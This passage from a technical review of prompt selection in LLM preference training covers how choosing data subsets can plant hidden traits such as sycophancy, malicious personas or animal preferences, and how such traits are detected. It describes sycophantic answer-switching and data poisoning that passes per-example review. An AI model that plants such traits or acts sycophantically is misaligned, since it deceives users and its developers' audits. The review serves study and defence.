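The published results don't settle which choice is safer. Yu and colleagues left safety evaluation to future work and noted that their reward didn't explicitly cover safety. The experiments with preference variance measured win rates on general instructions, which are weak evidence about refusal. A useful test would be to train one policy on the selected prompts and another on a random set of the same size, then compare how often each refuses dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The harmless requests are needed because a policy that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

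### Traits that no single example shows

Reading the kept prompts would reveal a missing dialect or a lack of unsafe requests, but may not reveal everything a model learns from the selection. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) gave models new traits by choosing which examples to keep from ordinary preference data. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with a system prompt describing a trait, such as always answering in Spanish. It then measures how much that prompt strengthens a language model's preference for the chosen response in each pair. It keeps the pairs with the largest increase, and another model is trained on them without the system prompt.

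The trained models came to prefer particular animals, replied in a language that did not appear in the data, or adopted an "evil ruler" persona. The effect also carried over to models from other families. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the researchers, add that the experiments removed examples directly related to the trait and used only English examples when the target was another language.

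The explanation rests on an approximation that works well for many language models. The log-probability of a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ under a system prompt $s$ is close to a product of two vectors:

$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \psi(p,r), \phi(s) \rangle$$

One vector, $\phi(s)$, describes the system prompt $s$, and the other describes the prompt together with its response. A trait corresponds to a direction, which is the difference between $\phi(s)$ and the vector for an empty system prompt. An example about cooking will usually point very slightly towards or away from the direction for speaking Spanish, even though the two have almost nothing to do with each other. Training on thousands of examples that all point slightly towards a trait's direction moves the model in that direction.

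Suppose each example moves the model by 0.02 units towards the trait on average, with random variation of one unit. Nobody could detect this shift in a single example, so a judge that reads examples one at a time can miss it. Over 25,000 examples, however, the shift adds up to 500 units, while the random variation typically adds up to only about 158.

Logit-linear selection keeps or drops a prompt together with both of its responses, as a prompt filter does with a fixed set of preference pairs, but it uses a different score. A developer who accepts a filtered data set from someone else therefore can't rule out a planted trait by checking that every example looks harmless.

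### Recovering a hidden trait from the data

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, September 2026) described a way to detect such traits. Its method, SALVE, keeps the model fixed and searches for a system prompt that would have much the same effect as training on the suspect data. It first learns a list of vectors that fits the data well when used in place of a system prompt. It then prompts the model to put those vectors into words, and builds up the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that fit the data best.

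The researchers tested SALVE on data from logit-linear selection, which chose 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs to make models either sycophantic or malicious. They first confirmed that training on the selected pairs strengthened the trait more than training on random pairs. An auditing model then read each recovered prompt and predicted how the trained model's behaviour would change. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt that clearly revealed the trait. Prompts recovered from random pairs almost always scored near zero, so false alarms were rare.

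The recovered text sometimes includes irrelevant material. One sycophantic prompt began with a promise only to compliment the user, then digressed into being judgmental about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on data deliberately built to carry a hidden effect, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest effect in a data set. A weak, accidental trait in an ordinary filtered set would be harder to find.

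### Signals in preference labels

A scoring model can also pass on a trait by choosing between responses, even if a neutral model wrote them all. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student model wrote five continuations of each number sequence it was given. A judge instructed to love a particular animal then picked a preferred and a rejected continuation, based on how much the instruction raised or lowered each one's probability. The choice therefore had nothing to do with quality. The student then trained on these pairs and answered multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal.

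With cats as the target, DPO raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control. Swapping the preferred and rejected sequences lowered it by 7.9 points, which is good evidence that the judge's choices caused the change. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred sequences alone raised it by only 0.9 points. The effect varied across animals and was weakest for pandas. The student and the judge were copies of the same model, which tends to make this kind of transfer easier.

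Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as a single bit of information, since it records only which response won. Their work shows that neutral text does not protect a model from a scorer's bias when training uses the scorer's choices. The scorer selected among responses, so the work doesn't show that dropping prompts would have the same effect.

### What a quality filter could do by accident

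In both logit-linear selection and the animal-loving judge, researchers passed on traits deliberately. The best evidence that this can also happen by accident comes from Olmo 3, whose training the Allen Institute for AI documented in full. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. They then challenged each answer with messages such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one.

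| Stage or training data | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12% |
| After DPO on the full data | 32% |
| After DPO on pairs from one strong and one weak model | 35% |
| After DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The preference data contained no examples of this behaviour. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations (0.004% of the total), and their corrections were usually reasonable. Chosen responses agreed with users no more often than rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%).

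The trained model's sycophancy came from the models that wrote the responses. In about half the data, a large model wrote every chosen response and a small one wrote every rejected response, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy.

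Blank and colleagues tried to filter out the examples most responsible for the trait, using a method that had worked on another unwanted behaviour, but removing 60,000 of them had no clear effect. Training on about 75,000 examples was enough to produce the trait at full strength, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the data without weakening it. Logit-linear selection strengthened the trait here by less than three percentage points compared with a random subset, probably because the signal was already spread through all the examples.

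A quality judge can contribute to this kind of transfer. For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues suggest that larger models write better answers and are also more sycophantic, so selecting for quality also selects for some sycophancy. But Tülu 3, an earlier model whose preference data also came from a GPT judge, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO.

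None of this is prompt selection, and traits mostly can't be passed on this way when one policy writes all the responses, as in the WildChat experiments with RIP. A filter could still shift a trait if its score correlated with the trait's direction. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 and both are normally distributed. Keeping the top 10% of examples by quality would then shift their average position on the trait by 0.18 standard deviations, while selecting 25,000 of 740,000 pairs directly for the trait would shift it by 2.2. The accidental shift is less than a tenth as large per example, but small shifts add up over a large training set, and a quality score could be slightly correlated with many traits.

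None of these studies tested whether an ordinary reward-model filter passes on hidden traits, so it is unclear whether a shift of that size would change a model's behaviour. Testing this would require training one policy on the filtered prompts and another on a random set of the same size, then checking both for sycophancy and other traits the developer cares about. Running SALVE on both sets of prompts might also suggest traits that nobody had thought to test.

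## Feedback loops over repeated rounds of selection

A filter that slightly favours one topic does limited harm if a developer uses it once, but the preference can grow large over repeated rounds if each round depends on the last. Rounds can depend on earlier ones in three ways. The policy's latest scores can determine which prompts it trains on next, the kept prompts can serve as examples for writing new ones, and the developer can retrain the reward model on comparisons drawn only from prompts that earlier rounds kept.

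### When the policy's scores choose its next prompts

Rules that favour high variance or middling pass rates partly correct themselves, because training on a prompt raises its pass rate and the rule drops the prompt once the policy solves it every time. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports this effect in a four-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 mathematics problems. Late in training, the model solved about 75% of the problems on every attempt, mainly because training had improved it, and could still learn from only about 3,000.

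The "highest mean" rule should have the opposite effect. The policy trains on prompts it already answers well, so their scores rise and the rule keeps them again, while the policy gets no training on the dropped prompts. This is a prediction from how the rule works, not an experimental result.

Permanently dropping prompts that look unsolvable is risky even under a variance rule, because the policy may later be able to solve them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained a model on the same 1,024 mathematics prompts for ten steps and continued the run twice from an early checkpoint. On average, 118 to 120 prompts went from no correct responses to at least one, and 103 to 116 went from at least one to none.

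Much of this movement may be luck. These counts used 64 responses per prompt, and with that many, a prompt with a true pass rate of 1% gives at least one correct response only 47% of the time. But the policy also seems to have learned something. On a separate benchmark that it hadn't trained on, it later solved 8 to 12 of the 134 problems it had failed at the checkpoint, and failed about five that it had solved. Either way, one group with no correct responses is weak evidence that a prompt is useless.

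However, prompts that are uninformative in one pass through the data tend to stay uninformative in the next few, according to *Act Only When It Pays*, the paper that introduced GRESO. GRESO therefore skips a prompt with a probability that grows with each consecutive group of identical scores (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026).

Other methods treat easy and hard prompts differently. *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes prompts with a pass rate above 0.8 but lets the policy try harder ones again. The pipeline in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) drops prompts with pass rates of 0% or 100% after each pass through the data, then brings back each dropped hard prompt with 10% probability and each easy one with 1% probability. Favoring hard prompts makes sense because a policy is more likely to learn a hard problem than to forget an easy one. But hard prompts still return slowly at 10%. If each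 pass gives a dropped prompt an independent 10% chance of returning, only 41% of the hard prompts will have returned after five passes.

### When kept prompts seed new ones

Narrowing can go much further when a model writes new prompts by imitating the kept ones. Suppose two topics each start with half the pool, and the filter keeps 60% of the prompts on one and 40% of those on the other. A model then refills the pool with new prompts in the same proportions as the survivors. After $n$ rounds, the favoured topic's share is

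$$\frac{0.6^n}{0.6^n + 0.4^n}$$

| Rounds | Favoured topic | Other topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

A developer who checked only the first round would find a 60:40 split and might reasonably accept it. The calculation assumes that the survival rates stay the same and that the new prompts copy the mix of topics exactly. In practice, the model that writes the prompts also has its own bias toward some topics.

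Self-RIP, from the RIP paper, is a real example with one round. Yu and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight prompts at a time from the filtered WildChat set and had it write a similar one. They removed new prompts worded too much like existing ones, then applied RIP again with the same cut-offs. For comparison, they used Self-Instruct to generate prompts from unfiltered examples.

| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
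|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, RIP | 4,538 | 57.8% | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 20,000 | 49.1% | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Self-Instruct, then RIP | 16,261 | 58.3% | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Self-RIP without the second filter | 20,000 | 53.6% | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Self-RIP | 18,812 | 60.2% | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Self-RIP did better than Self-Instruct on all three benchmarks, so starting from better examples clearly helped. The evidence for filtering twice is weaker. The second filter raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.6 points but lowered Arena-Hard by 1.6 and WildBench by 2.3. On the latter two benchmarks, the filtered human prompts also did better than the full method.

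The cut-offs that kept 23% of the WildChat prompts kept 81% of the prompts the model wrote from unfiltered examples and 94% of those it wrote from filtered ones. The model evidently tends to write prompts that it can answer consistently, so generating prompts may narrow the pool even before filtering. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the diversity of the new prompts, and one round can't show what would happen over many.

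The best evidence from several rounds comes from self-play on mathematics, in which one model writes questions and another learns to solve them. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied an earlier such system, R-Zero. R-Zero rewards the question writer most when half of the solver's attempts give the most common answer, and penalises it for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

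Over five rounds of R-Zero, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero's penalty for repetition fell over the same period because it compared only the wording of questions within a batch. Questions with different wording, such as a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels, can need the same algebra. The solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five. A larger model's score fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

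R-Diverse keeps a record of past questions and penalises new ones that need similar solutions. With this method, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, and the smaller model's score was still rising after five rounds, when it reached 52.6. Removing the penalty for resembling past questions lowered performance by 3.0 points.

Repetition may not explain all of R-Zero's decline. The solver trains on its own majority answers, which can be wrong, and errors may accumulate over the rounds. But R-Diverse also uses majority answers and didn't decline, so repetition was probably an important cause. These results show that the range of questions can narrow in this kind of loop, but they don't show how fast it would narrow under a rule like RIP, because neither system uses a learned reward model to choose questions.

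Training the question writer may make entropy fall faster. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined a system in which one model both writes and answers the questions. The model's entropy fell during training, but more slowly when the researchers stopped updating it as a question writer.

### When the reward model learns from the narrowed pool

Developers often retrain the reward model between rounds so that it stays accurate as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining makes the reward model considerably more robust but doesn't fully prevent the policy from exploiting its errors.

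Retraining a reward model can reinforce its errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a loop in which the policy produces poor answers that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those answers strengthens the mistake. The standard method treats the reward model as fixed during each round, so it ignores how the policy's answers will affect the next reward model. They add a term to the training objective to account for this effect, and report that it prevented alignment collapse in simple simulations and with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

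Selection could plausibly make this loop worse, though neither paper is about dropping prompts. If the developer in the two-topic example collects 10,000 new comparisons per round, in proportion to the pool, the disfavoured topic would supply 5,000 of them at the start and about 1,200 after five rounds. If the filter drops the topic's prompts because the reward model underrates its answers, it also reduces the data that could correct the reward model.

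### The theory of repeated selection

Concern about such loops predates prompt selection. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models that train on internet data partly labelled by earlier models. Suppose a model cannot tell nurses from doctors in a set of photographs, where two thirds of the people are nurses and one third are doctors. If it always picks the likelier label, it calls everyone a nurse, and the next data set becomes more skewed. The balance stays the same if the model instead assigns labels at random in the right proportions.

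They proved that the loop can remain stable indefinitely if it keeps receiving human data. If each round adds $m$ human-labelled examples and $k$ model-labelled ones, and training adds a bias of at most $\delta$, the total bias never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is $2\delta$ with equal numbers of human-labelled and model-labelled examples, and $5\delta$ with four model-labelled examples for every human-labelled one. The theorem assumes that the inputs always come from the same distribution, but prompt selection changes that distribution.

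Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, added selection to the loop. A model generates $K$ outputs, a user picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, and the next model learns to reproduce the picked outputs. When $K$ is very large, the probability of each output changes according to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

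If one output's reward is 0.405 higher than another's, each round multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 1.5, since $e^{0.405} \approx 1.5$. This is the same factor as in the two-topic example, so if the two outputs are the only ones and start out equally likely, the higher-reward one again reaches 88% after five rounds.

The main theorem makes three assumptions. The reward function never changes, it has a highest value $r_*$ among the first model's outputs, with some outputs at or arbitrarily close to it, and each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly. Under these assumptions,

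$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\text{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The average rises as long as there is any variance, but it can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the variance must eventually shrink to zero, and in the end only outputs with the highest reward remain. The variance may rise at first. For example, if the best outputs start at 10% of the total and all the others share the same lower reward, the variance grows until the best ones make up half.

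A seemingly neutral reward can make a model's outputs less varied. In experiments with image generators, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images per round, kept 2,500, and retrained the model on them. The images belonged to ten classes, and the reward was a classifier's confidence in its label, whichever class it chose. The class proportions became increasingly uneven over ten rounds because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still increased.

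They also proved a limit on how far the model can drift from the real data. Their theorem in effect requires that selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of candidates per choice. The limit is half for two candidates and about 1.6% for 64. In the experiment, a third of the data was selected, which the theorem would allow only for $K = 2$, so the result suggests that a looser mixture can also work.

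### Faulty scorers and changing preferences

A reward model with errors may not select for what people want. For a scorer $s$ and true quality $q$, the update above gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[q] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{p_t}(q, e^{s})}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{s}]}$$

True quality improves only while it is positively correlated with $e^s$ among the *current* outputs. The correlation could be positive in the first round but not later, once selection has removed the obviously bad outputs and most of the remaining differences in score are errors.

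*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) proves a related result for a mixture of honest users and saboteurs. If the saboteurs' preferences correlate positively with the honest users', the average reward still rises. If the correlation is negative, that guarantee no longer holds, even when real data is added. The result is only a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that the model must get worse, but it is a reason not to rely on fresh data alone when the scorer is wrong.

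Preferences can also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) analyses a loop in which users gradually come to prefer whatever the model produces. If the training data contains only selected outputs, any output with a large enough early advantage takes over. In the paper's experiments, a model that started with about 10% of its images in each class produced more than 95% aeroplanes after 20 rounds if users initially preferred aeroplanes. If they initially preferred cats, it moved towards cats instead.

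With enough reference data, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts. When 90% of each training batch came from the original images, both runs stayed close to an even mix. The proof requires far more reference data than that. Even with a moderate setting for how sharply users choose ($\tau = 1$), selected outputs must make up less than 0.3% of the data, and the experiments used much sharper choices. Wei and colleagues say that the constants in the proof are worst-case values.

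This model resembles the loop in which developers retrain the reward model, because in both the scorer adapts to what the policy produces. But all these theorems concern selected *outputs*, so applying them to selected prompts is an inference. It is fairly natural when new prompts imitate the kept ones, but weaker when the policy repeatedly selects from a fixed pool, because a prompt's score changes as the policy learns and dropped prompts stay in the pool.

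### Evidence that amplification is rare

Experiments with language models are more reassuring than the theory. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (May 2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or hostility to humans, then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth round or later.

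With supervised fine-tuning, traits usually stayed the same or faded, and the rare exceptions did not replicate reliably. The optimistic trait grew stronger in one setting with 24 initial examples but almost vanished with 26. When Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times with new random seeds, the trait never grew. Sycophancy grew in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model. In a related set-up with free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials, and the models that amplified a trait tended to become incoherent, including one that ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

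These results are consistent with the theory. The fine-tuning experiments involved no selection, which corresponds to $K = 1$. The factor $(K-1)/K$ is then zero, so the theory also predicts no change.

Roe and colleagues used DPO with the latest model's responses as chosen and the original model's responses as rejected, so training consistently favored the latest model's traits. When each round continued from the previous model, traits grew across a wide range of settings, and the models often remained fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

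Self-RIP also uses DPO, so a developer who repeats it should probably restart the policy each round. But restarting wouldn't restore topics that have already disappeared from the prompts. The experiments used the same prompts in every round, so they can't show how serious this loss is. They were also small, with 12 test questions per trait.

### Fresh prompts and reference pools

Adding fresh human prompts limits the narrowing but doesn't remove it. In the example with two topics, suppose a fixed share of each new pool consists of fresh prompts, split equally between the topics, and the rest copy the survivors. The favoured topic's share then settles at these levels:

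| Fresh prompts in each new pool | Favoured topic's share of the pool | Its share of the kept prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 87% | 91% |
| 20% | 76% | 83% |
| 50% | 59% | 69% |

If 10% of the pool is fresh prompts, the other topic doesn't disappear, but it keeps only a very small share. Even when half the pool is fresh, the kept prompts are more skewed than after a single round of filtering, which gives the favored topic 60%. Fresh prompts therefore work best with quotas or a less biased score.

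The choice of which prompts to add also matters. Wei and colleagues tried to keep four of the ten image classes at 8% or more of the output. Evenly mixed reference images failed for all four classes at half of the training data, and succeeded at 80%. A mixture weighted towards the classes at risk succeeded at only 33%, with about two thirds of the estimated cost. For prompts, this suggests collecting more on the topics that the filter tends to drop.

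A fixed reference pool is easier to maintain. The developer saves a random sample of the original prompts, includes some of them in every round, and uses the rest to measure how far coverage has drifted. R-Diverse similarly draws 30% of its training questions from earlier rounds, and removing this step lowered the score by 1.4 points. A saved pool can't include subjects that users start asking about later, so it doesn't fully replace fresh prompts.

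### Rescoring dropped prompts

Periodic rescoring identifies prompts that the policy failed early but might solve now, and it needn't take much computation. In the ARCUS experiments, sampling eight new responses to every prompt in the pool would have increased the number of responses generated by 18%, while rescoring a random tenth would have increased it by less than 2%. Since most prompts' scores change slowly, rescoring a small sample at regular intervals is probably enough.

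The sample could also favour prompts that the policy seems close to solving. Zhu and colleagues found that when a policy was about to solve a prompt for the first time, its failed responses tended to have more of their uncertainty in the first fifth of the text. They used this signal to change how the policy learns from failures, not to choose prompts, but it might help a developer decide which dropped prompts to retry.

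Another option is to give low-priority prompts fewer responses instead of dropping them. Gholipour and colleagues describe methods that do this and so keep the record for every prompt reasonably current.

Rescoring corrects for bad luck and for changes in the policy, but not for errors in the reward model itself. If a reward model scores a whole topic too low, it will probably reject the same prompts every time, so the developer needs an independent check to find them. When retraining the reward model, the developer could also collect some of the new comparisons on randomly chosen dropped prompts, so that it keeps receiving data on the topics it has been rejecting.
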